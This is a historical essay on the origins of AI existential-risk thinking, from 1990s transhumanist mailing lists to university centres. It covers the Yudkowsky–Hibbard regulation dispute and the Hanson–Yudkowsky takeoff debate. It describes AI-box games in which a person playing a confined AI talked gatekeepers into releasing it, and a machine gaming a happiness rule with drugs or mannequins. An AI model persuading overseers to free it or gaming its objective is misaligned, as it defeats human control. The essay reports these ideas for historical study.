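# How AI existential risk moved from internet mailing lists into academia

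## The people, institutions and ideas involved

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that very capable AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. In the 1990s, the people discussing it were mostly technology enthusiasts on a few email lists. By 2016, Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley each had a research centre that worked on it. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023.

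The people on the lists had views about what would make an AI catastrophe so bad, what would cause it, who ought to stop it and how anyone could know. The sequence of events is easier to establish than which of those views survived the move into universities and government, and why.

### The ideas

The oldest argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The unstated premise is that the designers get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Otherwise, the process slows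 down instead of exploding.

Good's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so his paper was not mainly a warning. He raised the danger as a condition, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace how later writers took up the idea. The most influential was Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay popularised the word "singularity" for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast, and raised the possibility of human extinction.

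The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes an intellect that far surpasses the cleverest people at almost everything, from scientific discovery to dealing with other people and making wise decisions. It could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and they do many things worse than a single person does. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A critic who argues that corporations are already superintelligent is therefore using the word in another sense.

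Bostrom also supplied the standard definition of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

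Many people use only the first half of that definition. *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, a University of Cambridge page about its own research centre, describes an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of our species. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), treats this narrower use as the more common one. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out two problems with it. Humanity will certainly die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe must be dying out early. And if our descendants evolved into a different species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone without anything terrible having happened. The rest of this report uses the term in Bostrom's wider sense.

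Much of this vocabulary developed among transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of body and mind. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians, a transhumanist group of the 1990s, as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. In *Extropy Institute information* (1997), a message to the group's mailing list, its president, Max More, set out its aims: longer lives, greater intelligence, more rational thinking, a move off the planet and the development of AI.

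Two later ideas draw more on moral philosophy. Effective altruism is a movement, begun around 2009, that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Neither is specifically about AI, but both are connected to AI risk by the number of future lives that could be at stake. If the future could hold 100 trillion lives, to take a purely illustrative figure, then cutting the chance of losing it by one in a million would be worth 100 million lives in expectation, more than almost any project that helps people alive today. This argument can guide action only if future people count as much as present ones, tiny probabilities are a sound basis for decisions, and someone can tell which actions lower the risk. Even researchers sympathetic to the project disagree about each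 of these assumptions. The publications of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for such questions, include both "The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Greaves and William MacAskill, and "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk", by David Thorstad.

### The people and the route

Five people matter throughout.

- Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence*, which The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described as a surprise bestseller.
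- Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, and gave the name "Friendly AI" to an AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity.
- Anders Sandberg was a senior research fellow at Bostrom's institute and wrote its final report, as the Oxford Times noted in *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*.
- Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006. Yudkowsky's posts there became the seed of LessWrong, a community site where much of the later discussion took place.
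- Toby Ord, a philosopher who also worked at Bostrom's institute, wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk.

The dates of the main events are mostly well established. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was a mailing list for discussing the most startling future technologies. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a subscriber recalls its split from the Extropians list, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message to 6 February 2000. The Singularity Institute began that July and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Burden and colleagues date the name change to 2012, but MIRI's own history gives 2013.

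The EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* dates the Cambridge centre's founding to 2012. Some chronologies give 2013, probably because the founders announced the centre before they had premises or long-term funding (*Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*). Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, reported that Berkeley's centre launched in August 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute lists its opening and closing dates on its memorial web page.

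| Year | Event | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Extropians list | Transhumanists open an email discussion list | More |
| 2000 | SL4 | A list on superintelligent AI splits off from the Extropians | Timelines Wiki |
| 2000 | Singularity Institute | Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found a non-profit to build smarter-than-human AI | MIRI |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford | Bostrom opens a centre for "big-picture questions" | Future of Humanity Institute |
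| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | A philosopher, a software entrepreneur and an astrophysicist found a centre on extinction-level threats | EA Forum |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Bostrom's book takes the argument to a wide public | The New Yorker |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, launches a technical centre | Conn |
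| 2018 | Global Priorities Institute (GPI), Oxford | Philosophers and economists begin academic work on how to do the most good | Global Priorities Institute |
| 2023 | Bletchley summit | Governments sign a joint declaration on AI safety | Timelines Wiki |
| 2024 | FHI closes | The institute shuts after 19 years | Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2025 | GPI closes | The institute shuts after seven years | Global Priorities Institute |

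### Framing as four choices

Here, "framing" means what people count as the harm, what they think causes it, whom they expect to prevent it, and what they accept as evidence. People who agree that AI is dangerous can still differ on all four.

The harm can be measured by the loss of future potential or by the deaths of living people. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history by death toll, but if civilisation then recovered, it might barely reduce humanity's potential. Bostrom's 2002 paper judges the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS by lost potential, calling them tragic for the people affected but "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". It also counts humanity never becoming posthuman as an existential disaster, which it classifies as a "crunch", even if nobody dies.

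An AI catastrophe could result from a mistake in the machine's goals or from rivalry among the people who build and use it, and a perfectly obedient machine would remove only the first of these dangers. In Bostrom's example of a mistaken goal, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The rivalry explanation is equally old. Timelines Wiki cites Cecil Maxwell, who argued in 1966 that nations would hand decisions over to machines because any nation that refused would fall under the power of the others.

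Another question is whether a small group of specialists should try to build a safe machine or governments should restrain everybody. MIRI has taken both positions. Its founders set out in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and within about three years had turned to the problem of making it safe. The organisation now holds that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone has solved that problem, and in 2025 it drafted an international agreement to halt development.

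The last choice is between reasoned argument and observation of real systems. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom states explicitly that a subjective probability is enough for a risk to exist. Some people feared that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because nobody was sure at the time. An experimental researcher would want to see a failure in a real system, or at least in a small model of one. Burden and colleagues describe the work before 2014 as largely theoretical and find a growing amount of experimental work after that.

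The same four questions apply to every kind of record the field has left: mailing list archives, papers and books, institutional histories, grants, surveys and fieldwork, government documents, and the records of the two closed institutes.

### Four candidate explanations

The simplest explanation of the framing is that the founders already believed it. Timelines Wiki describes the work of 2000 to 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism, and a transhumanist would naturally define catastrophe to include failing to become posthuman. If this is the main explanation, the four choices should already appear in the mailing list archives and should change little when the same people start writing for journals.

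Funders may have mattered more. The wiki lists Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key donors in the early period, and Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy (a large foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving) from 2013. In *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), Open Philanthropy gave "establishing AI safety research as a field" as one benefit of backing the Berkeley centre. But a grant to people who already agree with the donor doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind. It may only have determined which existing views had institutional support. The two explanations are especially hard to separate in Tallinn's case, because he co-founded the Cambridge centre as well as paying for its start.

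Universities also expect publications that other specialists will accept, and they lend their reputation in return. The University of Cambridge, for example, lists its reputation among the resources its centre would use. This pressure should make an author's journal articles differ from the same author's mailing list posts. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute may not fit this explanation, since it says it tried to shield its researchers from "ordinary academic pressures". But it also reports "administrative headwinds" from the philosophy faculty that housed it, so the shielding was at best partial.

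Finally, AI itself advanced rapidly from 2012 through deep learning, which trains large layered networks of simple computing units on many examples. Burden and colleagues say this gave researchers a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like, which encouraged experiments. MIRI says the success of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, led to much wider discussion of extinction. If this explanation is right, institutions with different founders and donors should have shifted at about the same time.

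Timing alone probably can't settle which explanation is right, because the events came so close together. The Cambridge centre's founders announced the centre in the year deep learning took off, *Superintelligence* came out two years later, and Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area two years after that. It is more useful to compare the same author's writing in two settings, or two institutes that had different funders during the same technical advances.

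## What the mailing-list and blog archives show

Most of the messages discussed here date from before 2005, when Bostrom's institute opened at Oxford. If the founders' beliefs explain how the field came to frame the problem, their dated emails should contain those beliefs. The archives should also contain objections, because people joined these lists to argue.

### What survives

The Extropians list was private at first. More (1996) recalled in *Re: History/archive of list* that Perry Metzger started it and soon handed it over. Anyone who wanted to forward a message needed its writer's permission. Freeman (1996) pointed out in *History/archive of list* that this rule let people give their views with some confidence that their employers would never see them. More agreed that this had been one of the reasons for the rule, and said there was nothing secret about the policy.

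In July 1996 the list moved to a new server under a new administrator, David McFadzean, and its messages began to appear in a public archive, as More (1996) told subscribers in *The Extropian Principles*. One of the archive's index pages, *Extropians By Subject*, runs from 25 July 1996 to February 2036. The end date is presumably due to a wrong computer clock, so the date of any message is worth checking against the replies around it.

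In August 1996, More wrote that the list "has always been private, but now it's not", and the public archive includes messages from 1996 and 1997. Some later accounts treat everything before 1998 as private, which puts the cutoff too late.

On 3 August 1996, in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, More told a subscriber that there was no archive of the list's first five years. Eight days later, in *Re: Old Extropians Archives* (1996), he wrote that he had almost all of the postings from those years himself, mostly on floppy disks, so he had probably meant that there was no public archive. Robin Hanson suggested that one volunteer collect everybody's private copies, along with their permission to publish, and then run a program to delete the words of anyone who hadn't agreed. More liked the idea, and in *Extropians list archives* (1996) he asked again for someone to take it on.

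In June 1999 Yudkowsky, then 19, heard that the mailing list's early posts were gone and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. In *Re: Nextropians*, More (1999) told him to relax, saying that he had practically all of them himself and believed that at least a couple of other people did too. So the messages from 1991 to 1996 may well still exist, but historians can't use them. They presumably include the list's first reactions to Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity.

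The programmer behind *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counted about 130,000 public messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, on subjects including Mars, cryonics, nanotechnology, morality, AI and politics. Wei Dai, one of the original participants, made and hosts a mirror because the original site was set to keep search engines from indexing it. After technical trouble, the list restarted on a new platform, whose archive begins about a year and a half after the mirror ends. Together, the two archives contain 256,000 messages over 20 years.

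The SL4 archive is more complete but awkward to use. It was still online in August 2021, when Ngo offered to pay for a more readable version (*SL4 in more legible format*, 2021). Someone downloaded every page and combined them into one 128-megabyte file, which crashed their browser. Wei Dai's website also has a copy of SL4, including issues of the Singularity Institute's newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004).

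SL4 also had a moderator. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, and said it was for advanced topics more than for repeating the basics. An earlier offshoot of the Extropians, the Singularitarian list, was stricter. Yudkowsky announced it in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), citing complaints that the Extropians rarely discussed what to do now. He approved each subscription himself, and in a second copy of the announcement he asked strangers to send an intended first post or some other reason to let them in. Someone who doubted the basics was therefore more likely to get a hearing among the Extropians than on either offshoot, so counting opinions on SL4 would probably overstate how much people agreed.

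### October 2000: how fast would an AI improve?

In September 2000 the Extropians were arguing about whether the singularity would be fast or slow. One subscriber described a slow version in which humans and machines gradually merge and almost everybody can keep up. Lorrey (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, explained the fast version, in which a smarter-than-human AI leaves everyone behind within days, weeks or months of its creation. People in the field now call these a soft takeoff and a hard takeoff.

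On 24 October 2000, Yudkowsky wrote to Brian Atkins about who else was thinking seriously about the dangers of AI (*Re: 'friendly AI' research*). One of them was Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, who had been trading comments with him on SL4. By Yudkowsky's account, Goertzel imagined a friendly AI that would become more intelligent slowly and still work "within the context of a human economy". Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, a very rapid rise in intelligence, and hoped to persuade Goertzel that this was more likely. Failing that, he wanted Goertzel to agree that "it makes sense to overdesign for that scenario".

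The fallback position is much easier to defend. It requires only that a hard takeoff be likely enough and bad enough to be worth preparing for, which is how engineers think about floods. But it makes the design problem harder. Someone who designs for a hard takeoff has to get the machine's goals right before switching it on, and can't count on courts, competitors, product recalls or a second attempt, all of which could help in Goertzel's scenario.

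The disagreement was mainly about what would cause a catastrophe, but it also affected choices about who should act and what evidence to use. If AI improves slowly, governments have time to act and researchers can learn from machines that fail. But if it improves in a week, only whoever builds it can prevent the disaster, and they have to rely on argument because there is no time to gather other evidence.

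This is Yudkowsky's summary of an opponent, so it needs checking, but it is at least consistent with a text about Webmind that reached the Extropians the same month, in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* (2000). According to that text, people at the company had discussed the morality of a future "global brain" and concluded that it would have the same flaws as human society. That sounds like a machine that would live among people rather than replace them overnight.

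Goertzel wasn't the only doubter. In September, Samantha Atkins (2000) had told Yudkowsky in *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* that she "and apparently many others" did not find his commonsense arguments about AI fully convincing. Despite his doubts, Goertzel became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007 and stepped down in 2010, according to Timelines Wiki. He still disagreed with what he took to be its central claim, that advanced AI would very probably destroy humanity unless somebody made it provably safe first. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel said he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not yet found a clear logical argument for the claim.

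### April 2001: a design for comment

Six months after the message about Goertzel, Yudkowsky published his own long answer. On 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, he told the Extropians that a "small subpaper" he had begun the previous September had grown to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the paper it belonged to. He invited comments from "the academic and futurist communities", but asked people to first check the list of frequently asked questions, which he had compiled from years of mailing-list discussion. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), followed on 15 June.

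Its main claim is that people worry about the wrong thing when they imagine an AI resenting its orders and rebelling. They imagine this because evolution gave humans selfishness and a taste for revenge, but an AI would have neither unless somebody put them there. Unbreakable laws like those Isaac Asimov invented for his fictional robots are therefore no help, and once an AI stops wanting to be friendly, its makers have already lost. They need to give it goals that it will keep as it rewrites itself, and enough understanding of morality that it can correct their mistakes.

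The chapter on policy took up only 34 of the 740 kilobytes. In the table of contents Yudkowsky marked regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology altogether) with a minus sign, and "selective support" with a plus. His argument for this goes roughly as follows:

- Computing power keeps growing, which makes it easier to build an AI without really understanding it. It doesn't make it any easier to build a friendly one, which does take understanding. Delay therefore makes things worse.
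- If some countries ban AI, progress in computing will put it within reach of countries that ignore the ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of a lone hacker in a basement.
- A committee or Congress would enforce whatever sounded plausible, probably something like Asimov's laws. And an inspector couldn't check the things that matter. A law requiring programmers to write modular code would have the same problem, because someone who doesn't grasp the idea will write code that only looks modular.
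- The best policy is to speed up Friendly AI and spread the theory among other projects.

Instead of regulation, Yudkowsky relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the safety problem. This is the weak point of his argument, because its first step is that enough computing power would eventually let less able people build an AI. He recognized the problem, and guessed that in a world with far too much computing power, humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects but not a hundred. His case against regulation therefore gets weaker as AI becomes easier to build.

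He had already adopted Bostrom's definition of existential risk, and noted that a badly programmed superintelligence came fourth among the eleven sudden extinction scenarios on Bostrom's list. The surviving PDF is a reissue that carries MIRI's later name and cites Bostrom's paper by its 2002 publication date, so it may not match the original exactly. But Bill Hibbard, a critic, quoted two sentences from the regulation chapter in 2003, and both match the PDF word for word, although he gave a different section number.

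*Creating Friendly AI* assumes, as a precaution, that people can't restrain an AI by force. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested a version of this assumption by playing an AI locked inside a computer, while another person played a gatekeeper who could let it out. Timelines Wiki lists three of these games, two in 2002 and one in 2005, and the gatekeeper released the AI every time. One of the gatekeepers was McFadzean, who ran the Extropians' server. The players kept their conversations secret, so no one else can judge whether the same arguments would work on a different gatekeeper. Three games are weak evidence anyway, but they show that Yudkowsky sometimes wanted something like an experiment as well as an argument.

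The early responses he printed were warm. Goertzel called the document the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler also praised it. The serious attack on its politics came two years later.

### May 2003: who should be in charge?

Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center and had written a book about superintelligent machines. On 9 May 2003 he sent SL4 and another AI list his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which argued that the fundamental error of the Singularity Institute (SIAI) was to ignore politics. Well-meaning individuals might have the breakthrough ideas, he wrote, but the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers whose owners would choose the goals. Corporations would choose profit, and governments military and political power. He argued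 that only a public movement working through elected governments could force these owners to build machines that served everyone, as earlier movements had forced companies to make safer cars and pollute less.

He also complained, on technical grounds, that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. This supported his political complaint, because a wealthy organisation could define the words however it liked.

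At a House Science Committee hearing in April 2003, Congressman Brad Sherman asked the witnesses how long it would be before AI surpassed human intelligence. Most answers fell between 25 and 45 years, and one witness hoped it would never happen. SL4 members had probably been discussing this testimony when Hibbard noticed how much they disliked the idea of regulation.

Yudkowsky replied within a day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). Few people want to destroy the world on purpose, he wrote: "The problem is people doing it by accident." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it values that fairly represented humanity, and that anyone who didn't would get a machine that didn't do what they thought they had told it to do. He concluded that people fighting over an AI's values were only "fighting over who gets to commit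 suicide".

He then listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, including that AIs are tools that amplify their users' goals, that everyone's AI will improve at about the same rate, and that a government worker can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. He rejected all six, "due to a different model of AI". He conceded that if a powerful organisation owned a program that had major social effects but couldn't rapidly improve itself, he might regard the dispute over it as "ordinary politics", but he was worried about a different kind of AI.

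In his reply of 11 May, also headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Hibbard denied holding several of the six assumptions. He said he had never claimed that building a safe AI or regulating it would be easy. But he argued that government workers did regulate nuclear power, and that nobody had managed to keep an important algorithm secret for long.

On 23 May Goertzel suggested that the real disagreement was about speed. Regulation and careful peer review might help in a soft takeoff, but the institute was mostly thinking about a hard one. Goertzel now expected a "semi-hard takeoff, which doesn't really bring much reassurance", so he had either changed his view since 2000 or been less of a gradualist than Yudkowsky thought. Hibbard (2003) quoted him in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* and accepted the point. Hibbard thought that intelligent machines could be decades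 away, and that the singularity would take years or decades more because a machine would need a lot of experience to acquire good judgement. He wanted regulation to begin once some project had made a breakthrough, because he thought starting immediately would be counterproductive.

Yudkowsky had a standard challenge for people who favoured regulation, and said that nobody had ever met it: name one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds. On 29 May Hibbard tried, in a further message under the same heading (2003). He proposed:

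- **A threshold.** Any machine that can learn and can perform at least N operations a second must start with human happiness as its only goal. He guessed that N might be 10<sup>15</sup>, with exemptions for harmless uses after an inspection.
- **Chip controls.** Any chip above a certain power would detect when it was part of a large cluster, and stop working unless the site had an inspection certificate. He set this power at N divided by 1,000 or 10,000, so at most 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second.
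- **Control of projects.** Either the government runs the only project, on the model of the wartime Manhattan Project, or it licenses private ones and puts inspectors on their design teams. The designers would have to prove that their machine complied.
- **Treaties.** Countries would agree not to use machines above the threshold for military purposes, with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

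Hibbard acknowledged that he had no experience of regulation or law enforcement, and that an AI needing only 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second would undermine the plan.

Yudkowsky objected to Hibbard's happiness rule, which relied on software recognising happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. He replied that a machine following the rule could satisfy it with a euphoric drug, or by covering the world with "tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work perfectly, he argued, until it was powerful enough to replace people. He also wrote, in a passage that survives in Hibbard's copy of the message (2003), that there is "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress cannot understand how little it knows.

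Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that an intelligent machine would build up a rich picture of what makes people happy, including family, freedom and meaningful work, just as a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. On democracy, he said people would have to decide for themselves whether they trusted their elected representatives or the institute.

I think the mannequin objection succeeds against the happiness rule.

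A machine can understand what makes people happy and still pursue whatever its designers rewarded, and the comparison with babies doesn't resolve that problem. But the objection doesn't apply to the chip controls, licences or treaties, which a government could use to enforce a better rule or stop a dangerous project. Yudkowsky could fairly say that the exchange confirmed his 2001 prediction, since the first detailed regulation proposed would have required an unsafe design. Hibbard could reply that a regulator can correct a bad rule, but nobody oversees a private project with the same bad design.

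People openly disputed two of the framing choices: whether the danger comes from mistakes or from rival interests, and whether specialists or governments should prevent it. The technical half of the dispute lasted longer. In 2006 Hibbard objected to a passage in one of Yudkowsky's draft papers, and Yudkowsky (2006) replied to four mailing lists at once in *Re: Two draft papers*. Yudkowsky later continued the argument on his blog in *Magical Categories*, using molecular smiley faces as the example instead of mannequins.

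Much of this exchange is easy to find because Hibbard, who was a party to the dispute, kept it on his own website. His copy of the message about democracy is an excerpt, with dots marking what he left out. His index page compares the institute's attitude to the public with that of the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. A careful reader would check his copies against the SL4 archive.

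### From building an AI to preventing a disaster

The Singularity Institute came out of the mailing lists. Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky met on one of them. In May 2000, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, they and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) discussed setting up an organisation, which they founded on 27 July.

The institute existed by October 2000, when Yudkowsky signed his message about Goertzel as one of its research fellows. Some later histories wrongly date its founding to 2005, perhaps because it moved to California in February of that year.

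Timelines Wiki has collected the purposes that the institute gave on its tax forms:

| Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, self-modifying general AI, and foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology |
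| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact |

Yudkowsky's views changed well before the forms did. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he published in January 2000, he wrote that he intended to spend his life bringing about the future it described. At that time he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out for itself what was right, so he thought the sooner someone built one, the better. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He then saw such a machine as a possible catastrophe and making it safe as the main task.

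The institute's work changed more slowly. In 2001 it launched a programming language, Flare, to help create a superhuman AI, and it cancelled the project in 2003. Even then, its remedy for a dangerous AI was to build a friendly one first. Its stated purpose didn't mention human survival until 2010, and the 2013 wording still allowed it to build a smarter-than-human machine "as necessary". For most of its first decade, the institute regarded building AI and reducing its dangers as the same job, so no single year marks a switch from one to the other.

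### The move to blogs

On 30 April 2003, just before the dispute with Hibbard, Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. The book seems to have turned into blog posts. Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 in association with the Future of Humanity Institute, and Yudkowsky wrote there almost daily about probability, biases, ethics and AI. Readers could now follow the discussion without joining a mailing list.

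In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog about takeoff speed, the question that had divided Yudkowsky and Goertzel eight years earlier. MIRI later published the 2008 posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a hard takeoff.

Yudkowsky's main argument was that an AI able to rewrite its own design would get better at rewriting it. People have improved their tools and knowledge but have never been able to redesign their own brains. He also pointed to evolution, where fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that dominates the planet. On this view, a single project might go from unremarkable to unstoppable in weeks or less.

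Hanson thought ability depends more on a huge number of separately useful pieces of knowledge than on a few deep insights into how minds work. No project can discover most of those pieces alone, so a project that trades and shares with others should beat one that works in isolation. Farming and industry both made the world economy grow much faster, and no one small group kept all the gains in either case. Hanson expected AI to cause another great acceleration, but one spread across an economy. He also distrusted Yudkowsky's reliance on new abstractions that nobody had tested on familiar cases.

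Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about how much a project can gain from its own discoveries before everyone else catches up. Neither had direct evidence. The precedents are one human species and a handful of economic revolutions, and it isn't obvious which of them a self-improving machine would resemble. The disagreement matters for policy because in Yudkowsky's scenario almost everything depends on the goals of one machine, while in Hanson's, laws, markets and property rights still have a role.

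LessWrong followed in February 2009. The institute called it "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" that year, and said that many of its visiting fellows had first discovered the institute there. In 2003 Yudkowsky had wanted his book to recruit programmers, and the blogs eventually recruited programmers and other people too.

### Who said it first, and who was listening

Dated emails are very good evidence of who said something first. Bostrom's example of the solar system being turned into a calculating device appeared in 2002, but a similar example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was clearly circulating earlier. Minsky had suggested that an AI asked to prove the Goldbach conjecture might wipe everybody out to stop them interfering. Yudkowsky reported this in his October 2000 message, though he wasn't impressed by it. The archives also help date the word "FOOM", which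 appears in Yudkowsky's first reply to Hibbard, five years before the debate with Hanson.

Much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk was probably already on the Extropians mailing list in 1996, and *a double feature on the extropians* describes constant surprise at finding so much of it in the archive. But anyone who searches 130,000 messages for early versions of today's arguments will find some, and it's easy to forget the messages around them. In August 1996, Eugene Leitl complained to the list about a "complete absence of technically flavoured discussions".

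The archives are much less useful for finding out what everybody else thought. About 2,000 people posted to the Extropians list, and nobody knows how many only read it. Hibbard wrote that most members of SL4 opposed regulation, but he could judge only from those who posted, and the list was moderated. Private conversations are missing too. The founders' discussion at the Foresight gathering left no transcript, and the archives record Minsky's views only as described by someone who had "written him off".

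Influence is even harder to establish, because an idea that appears on SL4 in 2003 and in a university paper some years later may have spread from the list or been thought of separately. The emails do make it unlikely that Yudkowsky got his views from universities or the large donors of later years. By May 2003 he had already settled on extinction as the harm, accident as the cause, a small group of specialists as the people to prevent it, and mostly argument as the evidence. But Goertzel and Hibbard had put slow growth and public control to the same readers in the same years, and Hibbard was the one with a university job. The founders' beliefs can explain where Yudkowsky's framing of the problem came from, but not why it won more support than Hibbard's.

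## How list arguments became academic publications

Hibbard got into print before Yudkowsky, so publication alone can't explain why Yudkowsky's view of the problem won more support. Hibbard's article "Super-Intelligent Machines" appeared in 2001 in *Computer Graphics*, a periodical of the Association for Computing Machinery. Yudkowsky's two chapters for Oxford University Press came out in 2008. In between, Nick Bostrom wrote the papers that supplied the subject's definitions and moral argument, which probably made Yudkowsky's concern much easier to present as an academic one.

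### "Existential Risks" (2002)

In April 2001 Bostrom gave a talk on human extinction at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. He then offered the institute's readers a longer written version in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, asked for comments, and wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper in March 2002, when Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department.

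That journal had started in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and one of the references in Bostrom's paper still uses the old name. It had referees, whom Bostrom thanks along with Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, Robin Hanson, and the philosophers John Leslie and Peter Singer. No readership figures seem to survive, but given its history, the journal presumably reached mostly people who already took superintelligence seriously. For more on badly programmed machines, Bostrom cites "Friendly AI 0.9", a document written for mailing lists. It was apparently the draft that Yudkowsky had announced to the Extropians the previous April, less than a year earlier.

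The paper sorts existential risks into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper:

- **Bangs** are sudden extinctions, whether accidental or deliberate.
- **Crunches** leave people alive but permanently unable to become posthuman.
- **Shrieks** produce a posthuman world, but only a narrow and undesirable version of one. For example, a few people might control the first superintelligence and impose their own values on everyone.
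- **Whimpers** are slow losses. Competition between digital minds might favour those that spend nothing on play or anything else we value, until only they are left.

Only the first class makes sense without the idea of posthumanity, which Bostrom defines in a footnote as a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives. If people stayed as they are now for another hundred million years, at peace and in comfort, Bostrom would classify the outcome as a crunch, though someone with no wish to be enhanced would call it a triumph. His definition never mentions transhumanism, but it contains a transhumanist hope because it counts lost "potential" and the classes specify what that potential is. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, call the worldview behind this early work explicitly transhumanist.

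The general definition can work without the classes, though. A reader can take "potential" to mean a long and flourishing future for people much like us, as many later writers have. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and leaves mostly open what that potential consists of.

The classes also affect policy. If never developing advanced technology is itself an existential disaster, then giving up technology can't be a way to avoid one. Bostrom draws this conclusion, writing that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risks would be "nil". Yudkowsky had put a minus sign beside relinquishment in 2001 because he thought it wouldn't work, but in Bostrom's paper permanent relinquishment would be an existential disaster even if it worked perfectly.

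He recommended international regulation and monitoring of nanotechnology, and was prepared to accept a pre-emptive attack on a country that refused. But he thought it would be better to develop superintelligence early, because it would help with other dangers and people would have to face its own dangers eventually. This was part of what he called differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. On AI, then, he was much closer to Yudkowsky than to Hibbard.

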